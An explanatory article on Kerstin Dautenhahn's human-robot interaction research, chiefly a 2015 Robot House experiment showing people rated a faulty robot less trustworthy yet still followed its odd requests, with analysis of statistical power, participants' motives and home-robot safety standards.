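# Kerstin Dautenhahn's research on human trust in faulty robots

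## Why study whether people trust a robot that makes mistakes?

Kerstin Dautenhahn studies human-robot interaction (HRI), or how people and robots deal with each other. Much of her work concerns home companion robots, which are meant to help people at home and keep them company. In 2015 she and three colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire in England published an experiment on how people's trust changes when such a robot obviously malfunctions. They reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) that people thought the faulty robot less trustworthy but went along with its odd requests about as readily as people whose robot worked properly.

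Mirnig and colleagues (2017) noted in *To Err Is Robot* that social robots could not yet operate without errors, but most studies assumed that they could. When something unforeseen happened during an experiment, researchers often ignored it or left that session out. This was a reasonable way to get clean data, but it meant researchers didn't learn how people treat a robot that fails in front of them.

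*Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, a short position paper by Salem and Dautenhahn for a March 2015 workshop, gives two examples of why trust in a robot might matter at home. In one, a robot reminds a person to take their medication, but the person doubts the robot's competence and so doesn't take the medication in time. In the other, a person relies on the robot too much, overlooks signs of a malfunction, such as a failing sensor, and asks the robot to carry them a hot drink.

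The first person's problem is underreliance, refusing to rely on a robot that is reliable enough. The second person's is overreliance, relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants (many authors call this overtrust). Making people trust robots more would help the first person but endanger the second. Likewise, in *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) described drivers who distrust a car's automated system and keep control even where the system would drive more safely, and warned that too much trust puts the driver and everyone else on the road at risk.

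Both definitions depend on how reliable the robot actually is, which the user doesn't know. The user can judge only from what the robot has done so far and their prior beliefs about robots. A visible mistake is therefore useful evidence, and ideally people would act on it.

Distrust can leave a robot unused. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, described SWORD, an armed robot system that the military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. Given the malfunctions, it is hard to say that the soldiers were wrong. By contrast, a bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts.

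### The group, the house and the project

Dautenhahn trained as a biologist before earning a doctorate in natural sciences at the University of Bielefeld in 1993, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kerstin Dautenhahn, Dr. rer. nat*. She was a founder of Hertfordshire's Adaptive Systems Research Group and coordinated it from 2000 until she moved to Waterloo, in Canada, in August 2018, according to the University of Waterloo. There she directs a laboratory for social and intelligent robotics. While in Britain, she did early work on robot-assisted therapy for autistic children, according to a 2024 account from Waterloo.

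Dautenhahn ran the 2015 experiment with three colleagues. Maha Salem, the paper's first author, was a computer scientist who had written her doctorate on robot gestures. Gabriella Lakatos came from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and had a doctorate on how people and dogs interact, according to the University of Hertfordshire. Farshid Amirabdollahian works on robots for rehabilitation and assistance, and now directs the university's Robot House, where the experiment took place.

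The Robot House is a four-bedroom home near the University of Hertfordshire's campus in Hatfield, with sofas, a dining area, a working kitchen and a conservatory on the ground floor. Dautenhahn founded it because her first studies, in a laboratory, had not gone well. Participants "didn't buy into the idea", as she put it for the University of Hertfordshire. She told the BBC's Zoe Kleinman, in *Step inside the secret robot house*, that they had felt observed and studied.

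The move may not have fully solved that problem, because the house is furnished like an ordinary home but is a laboratory in most other respects. It has more than 60 sensors, including some on the taps, kettle, chairs and toilet seat. Kleinman spent a night there and found the sensors extremely unnerving. The next day she received a chart of her movements, which included her visits to the toilet.

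The group wanted a setting close to the one in which people would eventually use such robots. *Views from Within a Narrative* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2014) explains how they created it. The robots and smart-home equipment were not stable enough for members of the public to live with around the clock, so the researchers invited twelve people to visit once a week for ten weeks and linked the visits with a story. Participants played the owner of the house. In earlier studies, participants had been owners in one session and guests or teachers in another, and the researchers suspected that this had left them unsure what kind of house they were in. To plan the visits, the team invented a couple in their sixties, David and Judy. David has a heart condition and keeps forgetting his tablets, so the group was already thinking about medication reminders before the trust experiment.

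The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British state funder of research, paid for that experiment through a project called "Trustworthy Robotic Assistants". The University of Hertfordshire's announcement, *Making robots more trustworthy*, put the whole project at £1.2 million over three and a half years. Hertfordshire's share was £375,541, and the university's project record dates the work from December 2012 to May 2016. The partners included the University of Liverpool and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Dautenhahn said in the announcement that people need to be able to trust the robots they come into contact with, and that her team would look at safety and trustworthy behaviour in home companions.

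The project combined three ways of checking a robot, which RoboSafe, the project's own website, sets side by side:

- Formal verification works through all of the robot's possible choices by mathematical analysis. It is exhaustive, but the model of the surroundings has to be vastly simplified.
- Simulation allows a much more realistic model of the surroundings. It covers only selected situations, however, and the people in it are simulated too.
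- User evaluation puts real people in front of the robot and looks at the encounter from their side.

The trust experiment is part of user evaluation. Even the best verification of a robot's decisions doesn't show what a pensioner will do when the robot drives the wrong way and then asks for a favour.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Research needs to distinguish at least three things that everyday speech combines when it says a person who does what a robot asks "trusts" it. Trust is an attitude, a person's confidence that the robot will do what it should when they could lose something if it does not. Reliance and compliance are behaviours. Reliance means leaving a job or a judgement to the robot without doing or checking it oneself. Compliance is narrower and means doing what the robot asks.

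Researchers usually measure the attitude of trust by self-report, asking people how trustworthy they find the robot, mostly on a questionnaire. Many also treat compliance as a behavioural sign of the same attitude, but that inference is uncertain.

Whether people do what a robot says is not a reliable sign of whether they trust it. Suppose a reminder robot has twice announced the wrong day of the week, and its owner gives it a low rating for trustworthiness. That evening it tells her to take her blood-pressure tablet. She checks the packet, sees that a tablet is due, and takes it. She has complied without trusting the robot or relying on it. Her neighbour trusts his robot a great deal, but he skips the tablet it reminds him to take because the tablets make him queasy.

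Hancock and colleagues pointed out that psychologists have worried about gaps of this sort for decades. They warned that a person may report trusting a robot and then not act accordingly, and recommended that experiments measure both reported trust and behavior. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) wrote that it was still unclear whether the robot features that shape people's attitudes also affect what they do, such as delegating a task to the robot.

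There is also no agreed definition of trust. Philosophers, economists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have each produced their own, as the Hertfordshire group complained in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues), a longer companion to the workshop paper. Some authors define trust mainly in terms of risk and vulnerability. Others stress confidence and expectation, and Cohen-Almagor, whom the group quoted, defined it partly as a belief in somebody's goodness. People who study automation mostly mean simply that the machine is reliable and predictable.

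The definition of trust affects what counts as evidence of it. A questionnaire can measure much of a person's trust if trust is a belief about reliability. But if trust requires having something at stake, a volunteer who follows a robot's instructions in a safe building may not be showing trust at all.

### What researchers expected before 2015

It is natural to guess that people lose trust in a robot that makes mistakes, and that once they lose trust, they stop doing what it asks. Some research supported each of these guesses.

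For the first half of the guess, the Hertfordshire group drew on earlier research on industrial automation. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated pasteurizing plant. The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust significantly, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Later authors also used this work to support the second half of the guess. Kraus and colleagues, for example, cited it for the idea that a machine's properties affect how much people trust it, which in turn affects which tasks they hand over to it.

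*Trust in automation. Part II* was a standard reference in 2015, but it looks less secure now. Lee and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and found patterns inconsistent with the original results. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed.

A second expectation concerned the size of the errors. The Hertfordshire group credited Corritore, Kracher and Wiedenbeck (2003), in *On-line trust*, with the argument that an accumulation of small errors may damage trust more severely, and for longer, than one large error. If that holds for robots, it is bad news for home companions that make small errors such as occasionally turning the wrong way. But the paper's model is about people's trust in websites, which can't physically collide with things as a robot can. It explains that trust by how credible, easy to use and risky a site seems to the visitor.

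The most conclusive evidence on robots came from Hancock and colleagues. They searched for every study of trust in robots, found 29 from 1996 to 2010, and pooled those with usable numbers, ten reporting correlations and eleven reporting experimental comparisons. In the correlational studies, the robot's performance (its reliability and its rate of failures and false alarms) had an average correlation with trust of 0.34, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The average for the robot's other attributes, such as its personality or how human it looked, was 0.03.

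The experiments also found that a robot's performance affected trust the most. Differences in performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect, compared with 0.47 for the robot's other attributes. Differences between the people involved had almost no effect, although the authors attributed this partly to a shortage of studies.

Robot performance was thus the strongest influence on trust. This result is less solid than it sounds because, as the authors pointed out, the experimental figure for performance rests on only two studies. More important for what followed, researchers had measured trust almost entirely by asking people to report it, once, after a single interaction. The analysis therefore gave good grounds to expect that people would rate a faulty robot as less trustworthy on a questionnaire, but much less evidence about whether they would disobey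 one.

Salem and colleagues doubted that findings on plants and websites would carry over to a robot with a social manner, mainly because of an earlier experiment Salem had done at Bielefeld without Dautenhahn. In *To Err is Human(-like)*, Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) asked 62 people to put away nine items in an unfamiliar kitchen while a Honda humanoid robot told them where each one went. For one group, the robot only spoke. For another, it added gestures that matched its words. For the third, eleven of its 21 gestures were wrong, so it might say "put it up there" while pointing at the floor. The spoken instructions were correct for all three groups.

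People whose robot made wrong gestures liked it more than people whose robot stood still (4.36 against 3.69 on a five-point scale). They also found it more humanlike and were keener on living with it. Some told the experimenter that it was "cheeky" or had been trying to fool them. Yet the gestures made them worse at the job. They failed to put away about 11% of the items correctly, compared with under 3% in the other two groups.

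The Hertfordshire group read this as a sign that errors can make a robot more likable even though they make it less reliable. That is fair if the comparison is with a robot that made no gestures, since the robot with wrong gestures scored higher than that one. It also scored higher for liking than the robot with correct gestures (4.36 against 3.92), but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that people prefer a robot that gets things wrong. The experiment also measured liking without asking whether the robot deserved trust, and people can like a robot without trusting it with a task.

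## What did the 2015 experiment do, and what did it find?

Salem's earlier kitchen experiment at Bielefeld measured how much people liked a robot that made mistakes. The Hertfordshire experiment tested whether people would trust such a robot, and whether they would still do what it asked. Salem and colleagues presented the results at the HRI conference in Oregon in March 2015, and RoboSafe's *Publications* page lists the paper as a nominee for the best paper award.

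### Lunch with a robot for a host

Forty people took part, 22 women and 18 men, aged 19 to 60. Each came to the Robot House alone. In the cover story, they were visiting a friend to make and eat lunch together. The friend was not home yet, which left the participant with the friend's robotic assistant.

In the group's earlier ten-week study, participants visiting the house had played its owner. In the 2015 experiment, participants were guests among somebody else's post, plants and computer. They couldn't find out what the absent friend wanted, but a robot that lived there might well know. A guest, unlike an owner, mostly can't judge whether a robot is right to say that the letters should go in the bin.

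The participants were also younger than many of the people the group wanted to build home companions for. No participant was older than 60, while the fictional David and Judy were in their sixties.

RoboSafe's *Robots* page lists two robots at the Robot House, Care-O-bot and Sunflower, which researchers had already used to help volunteers physically or mentally around the home. In their longer companion paper, Salem and colleagues call the one that hosted lunch simply the friend's robotic assistant.

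The visit had two phases. In the first, the robot showed how competent it was. The researchers had assigned each participant to see it in either a correct or a faulty mode. In the correct mode, the robot did what the participant selected and drove smoothly to its destination. In the faulty mode, it sometimes carried out a selection wrongly and sometimes set off in the wrong direction. Salem and colleagues described these faults as cognitive and physical imperfections. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) adds that the robot's spoken responses also went wrong and that participants noticed the malfunctions.

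In the second phase, the robot made four unusual requests, and these were the same in both modes:

1. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters that lay on the dining table.
2. It asked them to pour orange juice into a plant.
3. It invited them to pick up the friend's laptop from the coffee table and look up a recipe.
4. It gave them the password they needed to log in to the friend's account.

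The experiment needed odd requests because almost anyone would agree to set the table, whether or not they trusted the robot. A request to throw away somebody's unread post gives a sensible person reason to hesitate. People in the faulty mode had an extra reason, because they had just watched the same robot get simpler things wrong. If errors make people less willing to comply, this group should have agreed to the odd requests less often than the other group.

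However, this extra reason was not very strong. Turning left instead of right shows that a robot navigates badly, but it is only weak evidence about whether the robot is right about which letters its owner wants to keep. The request to pour orange juice into a plant pot also made the robot look rather faulty in either mode. The two groups therefore had more similar evidence about the robot by the end of the visit than at the end of the first phase, which would tend to shrink any difference in compliance.

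The researchers recorded whether people did what the robot asked and treated this as a behavioural outcome of trust. They also asked participants, in questionnaires, to rate the robot and to explain in their own words what they had thought about each request (see the next section). Kannan, Yu and colleagues' *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a Carnegie Mellon University student project modelled on the experiment, describes the rating questionnaire as coming at the end. If so, the ratings reflect the whole visit, including the odd requests, not just the robot's errors.

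Each participant met the robot in only one mode. Because nobody saw both a good version and a bad one, it was harder for people to guess what the researchers were comparing. But this also made differences between the modes harder to detect, because the participants themselves differed in ways unrelated to the robot's behaviour, such as how willing they were to pour juice into a plant when asked.

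### Errors lowered the ratings

People rated the robot's trustworthiness significantly lower in the faulty mode, and they also thought it less reliable. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) gives a fuller list: participants found the robot in correct mode more helpful, effective, reliable, competent, trustworthy and humanlike than the one in faulty mode. Araiza-Illan and Eder had worked on the same research project as the Hertfordshire group.

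Most of that list is to be expected from the research on pasteurizing plants and the pooled studies of trust in robots. It also shows that participants noticed the faults. If the two groups had given the same ratings, the obvious explanation for their similar compliance would have been that nobody noticed anything wrong.

The lower rating for "humanlike" is surprising because wrong gestures had made the Bielefeld robot seem more humanlike than one that stood still. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the Hertfordshire group compared its faulty robot with a correct one, not a motionless one. The kind of error may also matter. People sometimes point at the wrong cupboard while saying the right thing, but they rarely set off in the wrong direction after someone has told them where to go.

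The drop in trust ratings was probably large. With 20 people in each group, an ordinary comparison of two averages reaches the conventional level of significance only if the gap is at least 0.64 standard deviations (the writer's own calculation, which assumes equal groups). That is close to the average effect of a robot's performance in the experiments that Hancock and colleagues pooled.

### Compliance looked much the same

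Although the faulty robot received lower ratings, Salem and colleagues found that the robot's performance did "not seem to substantially influence" whether participants went along with its requests. Most participants followed the unusual requests in both modes, including people who had recognised that their robot was faulty.

Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 participants poured orange juice into the plant, which fits with Sarkar and colleagues' statement that more than half followed the robot's odd requests. By that count, 13 people, almost a third, declined. The figure combines the two modes, so it measures people's overall willingness but not whether errors reduced it.

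Salem and colleagues pointed out that people who complied with the requests would have damaged the friend's property and breached the friend's privacy. But the friend existed only in the story, so participants may have had nothing at stake.

If the two groups really did behave alike, there are two possible explanations. People may have known the robot was unreliable and failed to act on that knowledge, which would be overreliance. Or they may have judged, reasonably, that its bad driving had little to do with the letters. In that case they would have distrusted the robot's navigation but trusted what it said about the household, and a single rating of trustworthiness would not distinguish between these two kinds of trust. The experiment could have separated the two explanations if the faulty robot had made errors of the same kind as its later requests, for example by first telling guests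 to put the milk in the oven.

### The kind of request mattered

The robot's mode made no clear difference to whether people followed its instructions, but Salem and colleagues found that the nature of the task had a significant effect. For example, people were less willing to do something that could not be undone.

This result is encouraging for anyone worried that people will do whatever a robot tells them. Participants evidently considered what would happen if they complied, even if they gave little weight to the robot's record.

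But the requests differed in much more than reversibility. Pouring orange juice into a plant is the most clearly irreversible of the four acts, but it is also the strangest, and the request had no obvious purpose. Picking up a laptop is easy to undo, and the request also had a good reason behind it, because the guest had come to make lunch and the robot suggested finding a recipe. A person who accepts the laptop request and refuses the juice request may be thinking about whether the act can be undone, or equally about whether the request makes sense.

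The other two requests are harder to classify. Letters in a bin are recoverable until somebody empties it. A guest can log out of an account and the friend can change the password, but nobody can make the guest forget what was on the screen. Kannan and colleagues had the same difficulty when their robot directed people to put dish soap in the trash. They attributed participants' hesitation to the act seeming irrevocable, though anyone could have taken the bottle out again. In such cases, people may simply be reluctant to waste something useful.

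The requests also differed in whether they exposed the friend's private information. Those involving the laptop and the password did, while the one involving the juice threatened only a plant. The letters were private too, but the robot asked people to throw them away unopened, so the harm was that the friend would never read them. People might refuse a request because it is irreversible, wasteful, or intrusive, and four requests are too few to vary one of these while holding the other two fixed.

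The order of the requests may also have mattered a good deal. Salem and colleagues list them in a single sequence: letters, juice, laptop, password. If everyone received them in that sequence, the effect of each request can't be separated from the effect of its position. Washburn and colleagues describe an experiment by Freedman and Fraser (1966), who asked housewives to let a team of five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Women who had answered a short telephone survey three days earlier were twice as likely to agree. This foot-in-the-door effect would make people more compliant as the visit went on, and so more likely to agree to the laptop and password requests. Growing suspicion would have the opposite effect, because by the fourth request a guest has seen three pieces of odd behaviour.

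The last two requests were also linked. The password was useful only to someone prepared to use the laptop, so agreeing to the third request made the fourth a natural next step.

A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. The robot could ask half the participants to put the letters in a bin and the other half to put them through a shredder, with everything else the same. It could ask participants to pour water into the plant instead of juice, which would be irreversible but harmless. The researchers could also shuffle the order of the requests. The experiment gives good evidence that people discriminate between requests. Reversibility is a plausible explanation, but others also fit the results.

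### How large an effect could forty people reveal?

Later accounts tend to state the compliance result more strongly than the original paper, which reported that the robot's performance did not *seem* to have a *substantial* influence on compliance. The group's companion paper dropped both qualifications and reported that participants in the two conditions did not differ in their willingness to comply. By 2022, Washburn and colleagues were writing of this and similar work that even faulty robots had been unable to change people's decisions.

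The last of these doesn't follow from the first. A study may find no significant difference because there is none, or because it included too few people to detect a real one. The likelihood of the second explanation depends on the size of the groups and of the true difference.

The table gives the chance that a standard two-sided test would detect a real difference between the modes. The figures are the writer's own calculation, not the group's. The writer assumed that the researchers split the 40 participants evenly, with 20 in each mode, and looked at a single request to which each person either agreed or didn't. The test treats a gap as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

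| True compliance, correct mode | True compliance, faulty mode | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 80% |
| 80% | 50% | about 50% |
| 70% | 50% | about 25% |
| 60% | 50% | about 10% |

In the first row, the effect is very large: nearly half of the people who would have obeyed the robot refuse after it makes a few wrong turns. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. An effect half as large (70% against 50%) would still matter a lot to anyone designing a medication reminder, but the experiment would have missed it about three times out of four. The researchers would have needed about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

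Even if trust matters, the robot's errors should have only a modest effect on compliance. They would act mainly by lowering trust, and politeness, curiosity and affection for plants presumably also influence whether a person pours juice into a plant. The gap in compliance should therefore be smaller than the gap in ratings, which was probably not much larger than the smallest gap a study of 40 people could detect.

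Adding up each person's answers to all four requests would make the test somewhat more sensitive, but less so than quadrupling the number of participants, because someone who refuses one odd request is more likely to refuse the next.

The same arithmetic explains how an experiment of this size could find an effect of the request but not of the robot's errors. Everybody received all four requests, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to different requests. If six people accepted the laptop request but refused the juice request, and nobody did the reverse, that gap of only 15 percentage points would be significant. Comparing the modes meant comparing different people, which would require a gap more than twice as wide.

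The effect of personality is even harder to judge. The paper's title names error, task type and personality, but the group's summary of its findings reports results only for the first two. With 40 people, a correlation between a personality trait and trust would have to be about 0.43 to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is stronger than the average correlation that Hancock and colleagues had found even for the robot's performance. An experiment this small could reliably detect only an unusually strong link with personality, so finding none would be little evidence against weaker links.

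The difference in compliance between the two modes could be large without being statistically significant. If 16 of the 27 people who poured the orange juice had been in the correct mode and 11 in the faulty mode, compliance would have been 80% and 55% respectively. That difference would not be significant under the standard test, though most readers would take it as a clear sign that errors put people off. The split would have to reach 17 to 10 to be significant.

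Even if compliance were split as evenly as possible, with 13 people complying in the faulty mode and 14 in the other, the usual 95% margin of error would run from a 34-point fall in compliance in the faulty mode to a 24-point rise. "No difference found" is therefore a fair description of the result. The result makes a very large effect of errors unlikely, but it does not show that errors have no effect on what people do.

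## Why did people follow the robot, and what did the authors conclude about safety?

The Hertfordshire group had participants' written answers and follow-up interviews as evidence of why people complied. It discussed both in the workshop paper and its longer companion, along with the wider problem of making home robots safe.

### What participants said

Salem and colleagues sorted the written answers into categories, which they drew up from the answers themselves instead of starting with a fixed list. They arrived at three:

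- **Autopilot mode:** 26 of the 40 participants (65%) wrote that they had simply followed instructions. One thought a request was odd but "did not question the decision".
- **Experimental circumstances:** 8 participants (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment or wrote that they would not normally behave this way.
- **Regret:** 6 participants (15%) wished they had acted differently.

An answer could belong to more than one category. The three counts add up to 40, so if anyone's answer was in two categories, somebody else's was in none.

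A second person sorted a quarter of the answers as a check. The two sorters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.75 to 1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This shows that they understood the answers similarly, but it doesn't show that the answers gave people's real reasons. Someone who has to explain to a researcher why they poured juice into a plant may well say "I was told to" even if they had a different reason.

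The largest category, "I followed instructions", is also the least informative because it doesn't explain why people complied. A person might follow instructions because they trust the robot, trust the university, or feel awkward refusing.

In the interviews, some participants admitted they would have done anything the robot asked because they were so absorbed in the novelty of the experience. A few said they had been on autopilot. If novelty was the main reason, compliance might fall after a robot had been in the house for a month.

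Salem and colleagues called it "alarming" that participants were willing to follow a faulty robot blindly. "Blindly" seems too strong, since some who complied had noticed the requests were odd, and almost a third of participants refused to pour the juice.

### Trust in the robot, trust in the researchers, or obedience?

At least one participant expected a robot "to always give me the right answer", reasoning that somebody had programmed it properly, which is partly trust in the programmer. If trust in the robot itself had been the main reason people complied, the faulty mode should have reduced compliance as well as the ratings. It had no clear effect on compliance, although an experiment with 40 people could have missed a moderate one.

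Trust in the researchers fits this pattern better. A volunteer who assumes that a university would not let them destroy somebody's real post has little reason to care how well the robot drives. The same university was responsible for the robot in both modes, so this trust would produce similar compliance in both. Eight people mentioned the experiment unprompted, and Salem and colleagues suspected that more had acted for this reason, since they had not asked about it directly. Some participants also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, whom they supposed to be controlling it remotely.

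However, people who were sure nothing real was at stake would have had little reason to refuse the juice request, as 13 did, or to regret what they had done.

Obedience is another possible explanation, and participants occasionally mentioned Stanley Milgram themselves. In Milgram's experiments, published from 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and many obeyed despite being distressed. People can obey an instruction without trusting the person who gives it or thinking it sensible, so obedience could explain why participants complied with requests they found odd.

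*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports that robots can get people to obey them to some extent. Its first study analysed data from 60 people who searched blurry radar images for military vehicles. When they asked to stop, a coach used prompts from Milgram's obedience experiments to urge them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner. In this study and a second one, people continued at a robot's request for up to 11 minutes, though they complied less with robots than with a human.

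The researchers excluded five volunteers who recognised Milgram's prompts, because their data on compliance would have been biased. The Hertfordshire participants who mentioned Milgram may have been biased too, unless they thought of him only after the visit.

Obedience and trust in the researchers are also hard to separate. One participant considered a request strange but went along with it because the visit was part of a study, and described this as doing "as I was told". This participant may have been obeying the robot, obeying the researchers, or trusting the researchers to have made everything safe. The answers suggest that people had several motives and give little reason to think that trust in the robot was the main one.

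### Trust needs something to lose

One reviewer of the original paper objected that people can show trust only if they have something at stake or perceive some risk. Salem and Dautenhahn responded that an ethics board was very unlikely to approve a truly risky experiment. Researchers also could not ethically pretend that a robot was unsafe and hard to control, because this could cause participants unwarranted stress. Even if the risk were real, participants might still feel safe because they would know that the study had approval and that an established university was running it.

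This explains why the problem is hard to avoid, but it does not answer the objection.

An experiment can, however, give people something to lose without putting them in physical danger. In the radar experiment, people gave up time and effort when they wanted to stop. The Hertfordshire robot could have asked guests to unlock their own phones instead of a fictional friend's laptop, and an ethics board might have accepted that if the researchers protected the data.

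Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) added another condition in *More Than Trust*. Drawing on earlier work on automation, they argued that compliance indicates trust only if people feel at risk and have a real choice. They also criticised an influential evacuation experiment (see the next section) for asking participants whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, which might have prompted people to say yes and hidden their other reasons. In their own study, they asked people why they complied and took care not to suggest trust as the answer.

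The researchers ran three pilot studies with the same three situations. In one, a fire alarm sounds and a robot tells the person to follow it. In another, a robot asks for identification and tells the person to place it on the robot's back. In the third, a robot reports that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable. The first study interviewed 46 people after they had watched videos of a small wheeled robot and a larger, partly humanlike one. The other two each presented the situations to 50 people online.

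The table shows how many people said they would comply in the two studies that measured this.

| Request | Video, small robot | Video, larger robot | Online | Online, if a specialist had deployed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

Nearly everyone would follow the robot during the fire alarm, but often because they saw no alternative. One person wrote, "my only option is to follow". With the cable, people had a choice but did not seem to feel much risk. Weerawardhana and colleagues concluded that only the request for identification involved enough risk and choice to test trust. Most people refused that request.

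By this standard, the 2015 experiment is closest to the cable request. Participants could refuse, and some did, but the post, the plant and the password all belonged to someone else.

In the last column, compliance with the identification and cable requests rose by 12 percentage points when people considered a robot deployed by a specialist, such as a security guard or maintenance officer. People therefore seem to take into account who deployed a robot. In the Robot House that was always a university, so trust in the researchers may also have influenced participants.

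People also came up with their own explanations for the robot's behavior. Some supposed it was checking visitors' identification for security, and one was ready to listen to it because it resembled the intelligent little robots in *Star Wars*. A guest in the Robot House could similarly have decided that the letters were junk mail.

These choices were hypothetical, and the share of people who said they would unplug the cable ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the setting. The studies show that people can have many reasons for complying besides trust, but they don't show how common each reason was in the 2015 experiment.

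### What would make a home robot safe?

Salem and colleagues could not say exactly why people had complied, but they worried about the consequences of similar behaviour at home. In their main example, a malfunctioning robot repeatedly reminds a person with dementia to take the same dose of medication, and the person overdoses by taking the tablets each time.

They also pointed to drivers who follow satellite navigation too closely, citing 300,000 car accidents in Britain connected with the devices. But the figure came from a newspaper's website, and some of those drivers may have been distracted by the screen rather than misled by the directions.

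The group asked whether designers should distinguish between safe hardware, safe software and safe interactions, because these differ in how predictable they are. This would be useful in the overdose example, where the robot's hardware may work perfectly but a software fault produces extra reminders. These are probably just a nuisance to somebody who remembers taking the first dose, but they become dangerous when the user cannot remember and does what the robot says. An engineer can measure how hard a robot's arm pushes, but it is much harder to predict how every user will respond to a mistaken reminder.

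Salem and Dautenhahn also distinguished certified safety from perceived safety, which is how safe a robot seems to its user. A certified robot may still frighten its user, who might then refuse its help. A friendly robot may seem safer than it is, which is more dangerous.

The longer paper separates three things that a user may trust:

- **Physical safety:** The robot will not drive into the user, fall on them or injure them.
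- **Reliability:** The robot works as specified. For example, it gives a medication reminder if somebody has told it to.
- **Intentions:** The robot, or the people who program or provide it, have the user's interests at heart. For example, it will not secretly send health information to the user's doctor.

A person can have one kind of trust without the others. The faulty mode gave participants reason to doubt the robot's reliability, but not necessarily the intentions of the people behind it. Even a robot that is perfectly reliable in this sense can give bad advice. If a relative enters the wrong time for a pill, the robot will give the reminder at the wrong time.

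In the workshop paper, the group also asked whether users should need compulsory training or a licence, as they do for cars and industrial robots. In the longer paper, they asked what such training should include. Training might teach people to check a robot's instructions after it has made a mistake, but it would probably help people with dementia least, since they may not remember it when they need it.

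Salem and colleagues also noted that cars need regular safety tests, whereas robots bought for the home do not. Years later, in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023), Winfield and Studley noted a gap in the regulation of robots in private homes, as *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) reports.

Inspecting a robot could reveal a worn sensor, but not whether its owner had stopped checking what it said. The group asked what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. By then the owner would have good evidence that it was reliable, and might be less likely to notice the mistake. An experiment held over a single lunch cannot show how people would react in that situation, so the group called for long-term experiments, ideally in participants' own homes. It also thought studies of people who did not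 know they were in an experiment could be very informative, but accepted that no ethics board would approve them.

### Do safety standards cover overreliance?

ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Salem and colleagues acknowledged that it covered many hazards, including those from a robot's shape, noise, movements and autonomy. But they objected that it did not address how relying on a robot too much or too little could cause harm.

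This matters because certification generally depends on meeting a standard, as Winfield and Studley explain. A robot could therefore be certified without anyone testing how people respond to its mistakes. *Who Owns The Robot?* raised a related concern that the 2014 standard did not appear to address psychological and emotional safety.

ISO is replacing the standard. Its record shows that it registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025. The revision was still in final approval in May 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), so the 2014 edition remained in force.

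The gap appears to remain in the revision. An earlier draft of it, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has headings for mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots, but none for overreliance or underreliance. Some of its requirements might help indirectly, such as a section on how robots should indicate their status, which could make faults easier to notice. But in the 2015 experiment, people noticed the faults and mostly complied anyway.

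IEEE Spectrum reported that the revision sets no limits and proposes no test methods that might deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee told the magazine that this was a problem. The 2024 draft also excludes medical devices, so it would not apply to a medication robot that regulators classified as one.

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, comes closer to the group's concern. It was still in development when Salem and colleagues wrote about it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the following year and withdrew it in March 2023, when the current edition was ready. In BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, its head of manufacturing named over-dependence on robots as a hazard that needed attention. A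 trade summary of the first edition, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, also lists a robot's inappropriate "trust" of a human among its examples.

The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), covers psychological and social hazards but leaves safety elements to safety standards. The overdose example does not fit this division neatly, because a partly psychological cause, the person's over-reliance on the robot, leads to physical harm. BS 8611 partly addresses this problem by recognising over-dependence, but it is guidance and does not replace a test of whether people will follow a faulty robot into danger.

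Lakatos, who co-authored the 2015 experiment, has since worked on a way to find such hazards. She co-wrote *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025), which reported that there was still no standard process for analysing a robot's ethical hazards. The team adapted an established safety method in which a group applies words such as "more", "late" and "never" to each of a robot's functions. For example, applying "more" to a medication reminder raises the question of what happens if the robot gives the reminder more often than the user expects, which leads directly to the overdose example.

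They tried the method with five university researchers at the Robot House and thirteen pupils at a local school. The participants identified hazards such as a user beginning to trust a medication-reminder robot with wider medical matters. They also thought that, with all the functions they considered, a user might come to see the robot as an authority figure.

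## Have later studies borne the finding out?

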